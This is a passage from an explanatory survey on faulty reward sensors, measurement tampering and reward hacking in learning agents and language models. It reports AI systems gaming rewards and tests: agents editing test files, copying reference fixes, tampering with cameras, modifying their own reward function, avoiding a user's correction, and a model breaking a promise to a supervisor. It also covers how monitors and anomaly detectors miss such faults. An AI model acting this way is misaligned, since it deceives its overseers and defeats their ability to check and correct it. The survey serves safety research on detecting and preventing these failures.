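A monitor that follows the readings over time is harder to mislead, because the errors must also fit the way the system changes. Suppose the state changes according to x(k+1) = Ax(k), and only the sensors are faulty. The errors are then undetectable exactly when

f(k) = Cz(k), with z(k+1) = Az(k)

In other words, the false part of the readings has to be a motion that the healthy system could make by itself.

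For example, suppose the robot is on an even carpet, where it collects dust at a constant rate. The scale shows the total weight in the bin and the counter shows the rate. At any single moment, every combination of weight and rate is possible, so a check of that moment alone can't find any fault. Over several minutes, the weight must rise by the amount the counter shows. If the true rate is 10 g and the counter shows 14 g, the scale has to be wrong in a particular way for the two to agree:

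| Minute | True weight | Weight the scale must show | Error in the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 g | 0 g | 0 g |
| 1 | 10 g | 14 g | 4 g |
| 2 | 20 g | 28 g | 8 g |
| 3 | 30 g | 42 g | 12 g |

A constant error of 4 g in the scale would not be enough, because the measured weight would still rise by only 10 g per minute. The error would have to grow by 4 g per minute, reaching 240 g after an hour. If the owner then emptied the bin, the error would have to drop to zero at the same moment, or the scale would show 240 g of dust in an empty bin.

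Engineers describe this condition using *zero dynamics*, which are motions of a system that leave all its outputs at zero. The difference between a corrupt system and a healthy one whose sensor readings match is a motion of this kind, because the state changes but the fault cancels the effect on every sensor. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor that follows the system's dynamics misses a fault only if such a motion exists. They conclude that undetectability is "much harder to achieve" than with a static monitor.

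The static monitor also misses every fault in the machinery itself. If the bin has a hole and loses 3 g per minute, the scale and the counter are both correct at every moment, and only the slow rise in weight reveals the hole.

*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) compares static and dynamic monitors on a standard model of an electricity grid with 14 connection points. Earlier work had shown that a static monitor could miss corruption of as few as four measurements. A dynamic monitor always detects corrupt measurements in this model, provided that at least one measurement of a voltage angle or generator angle can be trusted to be exact.

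In a companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues design an observer that detects every detectable fault if it knows the system's initial state. If it has to guess that state, it may miss errors that fade at least as quickly as the effect of its wrong guess. It can also miss errors that have the same statistics as the noise.

### Two ways the robot can pass every check

Three unrelated faults are unlikely to meet the dynamic condition by chance, but a common-mode fault can meet it automatically. Suppose the robot's instruments share a reference voltage, and a drop in that voltage makes them all read 40% too high. The counter shows 14 g instead of 10 g, and the scale's reading rises by 14 g per minute. The motor model also predicts 14 g if its prediction is proportional to the measured current. When the owner empties the bin, the scale correctly shows zero.

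This fault passes because multiplying every quantity in the linear model by 1.4 gives another motion that a healthy robot could make. The three sources agree on every carpet for as long as the fault lasts. The tray with 50 g of dust, weighed on a separate scale, would expose the error because all three sources would report 70 g.

The robot can also earn undeserved reward while all its instruments work. Suppose it tips its bin out onto the carpet and collects the same dust again. The counter reads 10 g per minute, the bin gains 10 g per minute and the motor draws the expected current. All three readings are correct, because 10 g of dust does enter the bin each minute, so the problem is a wrong target rather than a sensor fault.

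A perfect sensor monitor would therefore report no fault. The scale shows a sudden drop when the robot tips out the dust, but that reading is also correct. The drop can count as a warning only once someone has decided that the robot is not supposed to empty its bin onto the floor.

The owner could instead measure something closer to what they wanted, such as the dust that leaves the house. Suppose the counter's readings add up to 3,000 g in a week, but the owner took only 500 g out of the bin. If the bin was empty at the start and end of the week, the other 2,500 g must have left it some other way.

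### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

The undetectability condition applies to the data the monitor receives. A monitor that also receives data on the agent's actions may be able to distinguish two cases with identical readings. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They use *measurement tampering* to mean that an AI system manipulates several measurements to indicate a good outcome that did not happen.

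They built four datasets of written cases, each with several yes-or-no measurements:

| Dataset | Outcome that matters | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after two pieces of code have acted on it | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions |
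| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewriting step adds if the condition holds, but may also add for other reasons |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The program's results on test cases |

The datasets mix sensor faults with wrong targets. Code that changes how the vault prints its contents causes a sensor fault. A program that passes its tests but fails on other inputs is an example of a wrong target, because the test results are accurate.

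Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the outcome, and a wider *untrusted* part, where they sometimes don't. The detector must separate real successes from fake ones, in which every measurement is good but the outcome is bad. It is trained without the true outcomes of untrusted cases. For example, the diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training cases and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake successes.

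The most successful method looks for signs of failed tampering:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements from the text of each case, using both trusted and untrusted cases.
2. Freeze the model and attach a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as its input.
3. Train the probe to separate cases whose measurements disagree from trusted cases, where the measurements are consistent.
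4. Apply it to untrusted cases in which every measurement is good. A case is suspicious if its activations resemble those of the inconsistent cases.

The method assumes that tampering sometimes fails. If an agent tampers with two cameras and only one shows the false picture, the disagreement provides an example of tampering that nobody had to label.

Roger and colleagues tried three other methods. One trains a probe to separate trusted successes from all untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes look stranger than real ones. Another removes from the activations the information about whether all the measurements are good, then trains a probe on trusted cases. The third trains the whole model further, but leaves out the overall verdict for untrusted cases that appear successful.

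Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its *AUROC*, which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one analysis of the diamond dataset, the probe for failed tampering scored 0.93 and the probe for strangeness 0.91. They then used only unlabelled scores to set a threshold for each probe, aiming to miss 5% of fake successes. The probes actually missed 3.8% and 3.5%, respectively.

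The results on the other datasets were weaker. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering was the best method but far from perfect, and some simple baselines ranked fake successes above real ones. On text properties, this probe beat the baselines, but by much less than a probe trained on the true outcomes did. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines.

The last result matters most for reward sensors, because developers often reward language models for passing tests. The failure has two plausible explanations. One is that a wrong program often fails only some of its tests even without tampering, so disagreement between tests is not evidence of tampering. The other is that the model predicted the measurements poorly, and a probe can't extract information that the model doesn't have. The model's AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be good was 0.80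 on function correctness and 0.75 on text properties, but above 0.9 on the other two datasets.

Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, instead of letting an agent discover it by pursuing a reward, and they did not train any agent to avoid the detectors. The scores therefore measure how well the methods recognise a fixed collection of fake successes, and may not hold if an agent adapts its behaviour to the detector.

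Later results on the two easier datasets are better. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the probe for failed tampering and got average scores of 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the original scores they report of 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from random starting values and the order of the data.

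Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted cases and confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. They hope that one learns whether the measurements are good and the other learns whether the outcome is good. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond dataset without using any measurements from untrusted cases, so it may help when failed tampering leaves no trace. They did not test it on text properties or function correctness.

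### Looking for the reason inside the model

The probes are an early attempt at a more general idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical vault with a diamond inside, some cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The computation behind the prediction may differ between the two cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to learn from trusted cases how the model usually arrives at this prediction, and to flag cases where it arrives there in another way.

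*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested a simple version. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They attached a probe to every layer and recorded the probes' outputs on easy questions from Alice. Without using any examples of Bob's errors, they trained a detector to measure how far the outputs for a new question lay from this normal range.

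In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use the model's parameters instead of its activations. They make many small random changes to the parameters and record how the model's error changes on each trusted example. They do the same for a new case, treating the model's original answer as correct. If the same mechanism produced the answers to the new case and a trusted example, the errors on the two should tend to rise and fall together. A low correlation with the trusted examples suggests an unusual mechanism.

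They tested the method on *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. In language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even on models with disguised activations that defeated other detectors. On images, its average score over seven types of backdoor and four datasets was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

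These scores are strong evidence that a model's parameters or activations can reveal an unusual mechanism. Whether a natural reward fault would create such a mechanism is less clear. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers can't reliably obtain models that develop abnormal reasoning on their own. Anthropic, which built probes for models with backdoors, suspects the signal may be clear partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and considers natural cases an open question.

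Detection also depends on details that shouldn't matter. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, added random names to the prompts of quirky models, detection became significantly worse. EleutherAI later trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way as Mistral 7B, and detection was much worse on tasks other than arithmetic. Llama still showed the quirky behaviour, but its activations for Alice and Bob were closer together. The researchers called these results discouraging.

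One reason may be that current methods for breaking down a network's activity, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), identify which internal features are active but not which mechanisms produced them.

Another approach is to train the detector on examples of both normal behaviour and reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trains a classifier on the activations of both. This requires known examples of the fault, which designers don't have if they haven't discovered the sensor fault.

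Even a detector that recognises unusual mechanisms would have to separate tampering from harmless novelty. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, gives the example of a robber who attacks a diamond vault with tiny robots. The AI protecting the vault defeats them with tiny robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never appeared in the trusted cases, so the detector raises a false alarm. The author expects such false alarms to be common and adds that nobody at ARC had a working algorithm for the general problem.

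ARC's proposed solution again relies on half-finished tampering often leaving the sensors in disagreement. If the AI honestly guards the diamond, skipping some of its actions may let the robber succeed, but the cameras will still agree. But if it tampers with two cameras, skipping the tampering on one of them makes them disagree. A model that could predict the result of each partial plan might therefore expose the tampering before anyone carried out the plan.

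According to the essay, the test may miss an AI that hires people to tamper with the cameras, because there may be no partial plan that produces a disagreement. The test could also flag an honest AI that protects both cameras from a robber, because removing half of its protection would let the robber corrupt one of them.

For the cleaning robot, the test could expose a plan to corrupt its three sources separately, because corrupting only one or two would make the readings differ. It would not expose the robot tipping out dust to collect it again. If the robot tipped out half as much, it would collect less, but the readings from the counter, the scale and the motor model would still agree.

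## When maximising reward leads the agent to the fault

Few accidental faults pass every check, but a learning agent makes those few more important. It tries many behaviours and repeats the ones that earn the most reward, so a single undetected fault that inflates the reward reading can come to dominate the agent's behaviour.

### Three assumptions that learning breaks

Classical diagnosis usually assumes that faults arise independently of the monitor, that they are rare where the system operates, and that the operator wants to avoid them. These assumptions hold for a worn bearing in an aircraft engine, but a faulty reward sensor can violate all three even if the agent has no intent to deceive.

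Suppose the cleaning robot's designer withholds the reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Honest cleaning earns 10 g per minute. Rocking back and forth makes the counter show 20 g, but the monitor catches it nine times out of ten, so it earns only 2 g on average. Working with a nearly empty battery causes the shared-voltage fault described earlier, so every instrument shows 14 g and the monitor never reacts. Training therefore favours working with a low battery, even if the robot doesn't know there is a monitor. The faults that survive training are the ones the monitor misses, so they are no longer independent of it. Updating the monitor during training may not solve this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators and policies often adapt to each other until they share blind spots.

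Even if few states are corrupt, an agent can spend most of its time in them, because it chooses where to go. Everitt and colleagues tested this in their paper on corrupt rewards, using a grid of 25 tiles. The only corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while another tile had a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward averaged 0.92 and its true reward averaged less than 0.01. The earlier calculation, in which most alarms were false, doesn't apply to this agent because it assumed one corrupt episode in a thousand, and here nearly every step is corrupt.

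A learned reward model can fail in the same way after passing its tests. For example, a model might be perfect except in the shower, where it overestimates the reward by 1, and be tested on data from a robot that spends 0.1% of its time there. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the model's output sends the robot into the shower and keeps it there. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, but also shows that a reward model with a low error can still produce a policy with a large regret, mainly because optimisation changes which situations the agent meets.

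The third assumption fails because some faults increase the agent's reward. A pilot wants to know if the airspeed sensor reads too high, but a robot whose dust counter reads 4 g too high gets more reward than it should. Even if errors in both directions are equally common, the robot will avoid rooms where the counter reads too low and settle in one where the counter reads too high.

### One missed fault can be enough

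Suppose that the reward sensor reads too high in 100 states, and that a monitor flags each of them with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The monitor will miss five of these states on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. An agent that loses its reward in flagged states learns to avoid them, and may then settle in the unflagged corrupt state with the highest reading. All the corruption it experiences from then on would go undetected, even though the monitor had flagged about 95% of the corrupt states.

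The table gives the chance of missing at least one corrupt state.

| Chance of flagging each state | 1 corrupt state | 10 corrupt states | 100 corrupt states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

With 100 corrupt states, the monitor would have to flag each one with a probability of about 99.95% to keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%.

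The damage depends on why the monitor missed the fault. If noise hid the fault on the first visit, an agent that stays in that state gives the monitor more chances to detect it. If each visit has an independent 95% chance of detection, the monitor would miss the fault on three visits in a row about once in 8,000 times. If the fault is in a blind spot, as with the low battery, further visits don't make detection more likely.

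A monitor that detects larger errors more reliably also limits how much a missed fault can add to the reward. If it always catches errors above 2 g, a missed fault can add at most 2 g. But an error that satisfies the undetectability condition can be any size.

### What the agent gains from a working monitor

So far, the agent has reached the fault by trial and error, but a more capable agent might predict how a repair would change its reward. If the dust counter reads 4 g too low, a repair raises the reward from 6 g to 10 g per minute, so an agent that values observed reward has a reason to report the fault. If the counter reads 4 g too high, a repair lowers the reward by 4 g per minute. The agent therefore benefits from a monitor only when the monitor finds faults that lower the reward.

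Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an extreme case. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Each agent has access to a *delusion box*, a program between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can rewrite as it likes. They compared four agents with different aims:

| What the agent seeks | Does it use the box? | Why |
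|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set its reward to the maximum of 1 |
| A goal defined by observations | Yes | It can produce the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can make its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Not consistently | Observations it has programmed tell it little about the world |

The argument for the reward-seeking agent compares two expected rewards. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box yields at least P. Not using it yields at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

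P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau (2011) write these arguments formally, but Bill Hibbard cautions in *Model-based Utility Functions* that they are not complete proofs.

A reward-seeking agent can write a program that replaces its reward and leaves its other observations unchanged. It could still know what was happening around it, and it would know the reward was false because it had written the program. Detecting and isolating the fault would then be trivial, but the agent would gain nothing by correcting it.

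Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. The box already provides the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if someone or something changes the code that uses the box, as an engineer might do to repair the agent.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

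One way to remove the incentive is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the program that calculates the reward from tampering with the data that program receives. It defines an agent as having an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if the agent can do so and the event increases its observed reward. The paper finds such goals by drawing a diagram of causes and looking for paths from an action to the reward that pass through the reward program or its inputs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for single decisions, a test of this kind identifies every incentive that the diagram alone can rule out.

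An ordinary agent evaluates each future state S_t with the reward function it will have at that time, Θ_t. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea the 2021 tampering paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber, an agent that plans at time k uses its present reward function for the whole future:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

For instance, the cleaning robot could spend one minute changing its reward program so that every gram counts double. Over ten minutes, it would earn 100 points by cleaning the whole time and 9 × 20 = 180 by changing the program first. If the robot judges the change by its present reward function, changing the program first is worth only 9 × 10 = 90, so it has no reason to do so.

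This doesn't settle how the agent treats repairs. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A visit to the user corrects it, and the agent can also step on special tiles that change the rewards. The researchers work out what three ideal agents would do:

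- An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both.
- A current-reward agent that anticipates how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks.
- A current-reward agent that plans as if its reward function will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the special tiles. It ends up collecting diamonds.

The second agent never tampers with its reward function, but it preserves the fault. The third allows the repair but doesn't diagnose anything, because the correction comes from the user. Its lack of incentive also depends on two assumptions: the reward function must not directly affect the world, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent.

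Current-reward planning also does not stop the agent from tampering with the program's inputs. In a second grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens, and the unchanged reward function will count them as real diamonds. Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers sticking on the pictures can still believe that the real diamonds are elsewhere. For this to work, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. If a sensor was faulty from the start, the agent's beliefs may be wrong.

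A different design gives the agent a reason to look for faults. A *direct learning* agent resembles the corruption-aware agent described earlier, but it learns about the intended reward from what the user tells it. Under assumptions like those above, it has no reason to influence this evidence except to make it more informative. It ignores any source it knows to be unreliable. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify how the evidence relates to the intended reward, and a mistake there could make the agent ignore a correct repair. The agent might also forcefully interrogate the user to get better information.

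### Whether trained models seek reward

These arguments about motive assume that the agent values reward, which Alex Turner disputes in *Reward is not the optimization target*. A later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, distinguishes increasing the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended solutions to a task. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended solution, but this doesn't show that it values reward. Turner argues that nearly all the reward hacking seen in language models is of the second kind.

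The objection is a good reason not to infer motive from behaviour, but the selection effect doesn't depend on motive. It requires only that training reinforce whatever scores well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four games with loopholes, one of which involved reward tampering, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Their standard performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved, so in those cases the scores would not have exposed the problem.

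There was little evidence on motive until recently. In 2024, Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious forms of misbehaviour. In rare cases, the models then modified their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do.

Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They trained models on invented documents about what the models' grader rewards, then gave them choices where the grader's supposed preference conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. Apollo Research,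 which took part in the study, gives the figures for an earlier version as 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader rewards. It doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake, and the promise test didn't involve altering the reward signal. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a similar tendency in models that can see a running score. Reinforcement learning taught them to pursue the displayed payoff in new kinds of task, even when this reduced the real payoff. An agent with this habit would be a poor choice for reporting that its own score was too high.

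### Choosing at random among good options

A designer who can't remove the motive may be able to make the agent optimise less strongly. The quantilising agent of Everitt and colleagues does this by choosing at random among states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. If a fraction f of all states is corrupt, and good states are as common as the theorem requires, its average true reward is at least

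δ [1 − f / (1 − δ)]

The factor δ is the minimum true reward of a sound state above the threshold. The bracket is a lower bound on the probability of choosing a sound state, because at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. Raising δ raises the minimum reward of these sound states but leaves fewer of them, so the agent becomes more likely to choose a corrupt state. The best value is δ = 1 − √f, which gives the regret bound quoted earlier, 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

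Randomness would not help if faults themselves occurred at random. The agent must also randomise over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that occasionally acts at random still spends most of its time in the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent chooses each state half the time.

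Quantilisation also makes an imperfect monitor more useful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are corrupt, and a monitor flags 95 of those and no sound states. A maximiser may still settle in one of the five corrupt states the monitor missed. If a quantilising agent avoids the flagged states, the corrupt fraction of the states it chooses from falls from 1% to about 0.05%. Its regret bound then falls from 0.19 to 0.04, provided the remaining states still satisfy the theorem's conditions.

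The grid experiment also included quantilising agents. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps, with one, two or four good tiles. The last row shows what an agent would earn by choosing purely at random among the high-reward tiles.

| Agent | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
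| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Random choice, calculated | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four good tiles, the results are close to the calculation and far better than the standard learner's. With one, they fall short of the calculation, especially at the highest threshold. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the simple theory doesn't explain why their results differ. Results also vary greatly between runs, because an agent that chooses the corrupt tile stays there.

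Most real tasks don't let an agent collect a high reward by staying in one state, so the general version chooses at random among high-scoring policies. It requires these policies to get their reward from separate sets of states, because otherwise they might all get it from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every fixed policy. Its guarantee is also weak when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards.

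They expect the method to suit the boat race, where circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. By giving up about that much score, the agent could choose from a wide range of winning routes. The method is less promising where nearly all the highest-scoring options are corrupt.

### Training an auditor against a hacker

A designer can also look for the faults an optimiser would find before training the real agent. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, present a method with two stages:

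1. A language model called the Hacker learns to produce answers that score highly on a fixed reward model. Meanwhile, a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor suspects it, so it also learns to avoid detection.
2. The developers stop training the Auditor and use it while they train the real model. If A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, the model receives the reward R × A^γ, where γ sets how severely to penalise suspicion.

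In the first stage, the Auditor's examples of exploits are Hacker answers that score higher than the answer people preferred, especially those whose activations in the reward model differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. The genuine examples are preferred answers that the researchers checked against separate measures of quality, so the method relies on information from outside the reward model.

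Among answers with similarly high rewards, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average A of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on *sycophancy* (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), needlessly long answers, and programs that exploit visible tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. They also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers to see whether that would be enough without an Auditor.

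| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that exploit tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor greatly reduced all three problems without making the models less useful. The share of programs that passed hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% with ordinary training to 38.4%. However, the model still exploited the visible tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The selection effect may explain this, since the Auditor's two error rates on code were only 5.6% and 5.2%, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

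Those error rates may also be optimistic. In a separate comparison of training methods, the Auditor's average AUROC was 0.82. Error rates that small would give a higher AUROC on the same data, so the Auditor's accuracy evidently depends on which answers it judges.

In the second stage, the real model trains against a fixed Auditor. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand this because it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it. That is reasonable for exploits the Hacker discovered, but a more capable model, or one trained for longer, could find others.

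Exploits also transfer between tasks more readily than the ability to detect them does. Training a Hacker only to exploit code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced the rate of code exploits from 61.3% to only 48.2%, whereas one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Developers therefore need some idea of which faults to expect. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations. It may miss errors in the human preferences themselves, because the Auditor learns what a genuine answer looks like from the answers people preferred.

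## Faulty checkers in the training of language models

Beigi and colleagues' Hacker attacked a learned reward model. Developers can avoid learned reward models for problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. This program, the checker, is then the reward sensor. Its faults are easier to study than most, because researchers can compare its verdicts with more careful ones or add errors on purpose.

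A typical training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

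If the checker accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25. Before the division, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each rejected one −0.25. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### How often checkers are wrong

Answer matchers compare the model's final answer with an answer key, and they mostly fail by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected about 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. For instance, a matcher may reject "180 minutes" because the key has "3 hours".

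*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that another matcher had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false-rejection rate, which also depends on how many right answers the matcher accepted.

A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. The audit also found a matcher that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more.

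Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, more often accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of these accepted programs were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests written by language models tended to reject correct fixes instead; 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference fix.

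Model judges are usually too lenient. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges also accept answers with no content. When the answer was only a symbol or a phrase that might open a solution, the average false-acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, all models from 2024. But the reward model AceMath-7B-RM was too strict in one test, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

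### Faults logged in one training pipeline

During training, a coding agent works in a copy of a software repository, and a grader later runs tests on the result. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for this kind of training and list six faults they found in its rewards. The rates are from before they added defences.

| Fault | Cause | Rate | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
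| Agent reads the repository's history | Agent | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | Agent | 1.9% | Restrict network access |
| Agent edits the test files | Agent | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo any edits |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | Environment | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| Grader needs network access | Environment | Not measured | Package everything the grader needs |
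| Repository is only partly built | Environment | Not measured | Report a setup failure, not a reward of zero |

Only some of the agent's shortcuts are sensor faults. If the agent edits the tests, their results no longer show whether the code works, which is a sensor fault. If it copies the fix from the repository's history, the tests correctly show that the code works, but the designer wanted the agent to solve the problem itself. The fault in that case is a wrong target.

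Faults in the environment waste training, but they do not necessarily teach the agent anything. For example, if the grader applies the reference fix and every attempt passes, all the advantages are zero. The agent's shortcuts are more dangerous. They earn more reward than honest attempts that fail, so training reinforces them.

Du and colleagues also give an example of isolating a fault. In one run, the average reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150, which could have meant that the agent was getting worse. The researchers could not have identified the cause from the reward alone, but they had also logged why each attempt ended. Using these logs, they found that only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the grader, and they traced the problem to the task setup. If the other 112 attempts counted as failures and the 60 succeeded at the earlier rate, the average would have been 0.19, so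 the missing attempts could explain most of the drop.

### How errors scale the learning signal

Let a again be the fraction of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and b the fraction of right answers that it rejects. Suppose that its errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call *Youden's index*. If a fraction p of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward is

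q = (1 − p)(1 − b) + pa = 1 − b − Jp

Subtracting q from the two averages gives the expected advantages, before GRPO's division:

right answer: Jp

wrong answer: −J(1 − p)

With a perfect checker, they would be p and −(1 − p). The errors therefore multiply the whole learning signal by J. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the signal is 70% as strong as it should be.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). In the simplest case, the fraction of wrong answers changes at the rate

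dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, so the model learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to change. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and training makes the model worse. A smaller positive J slows learning but leads to the same end point, so a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

The researchers tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly changed the test results to produce different error rates and trained five models for each setting. The original model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

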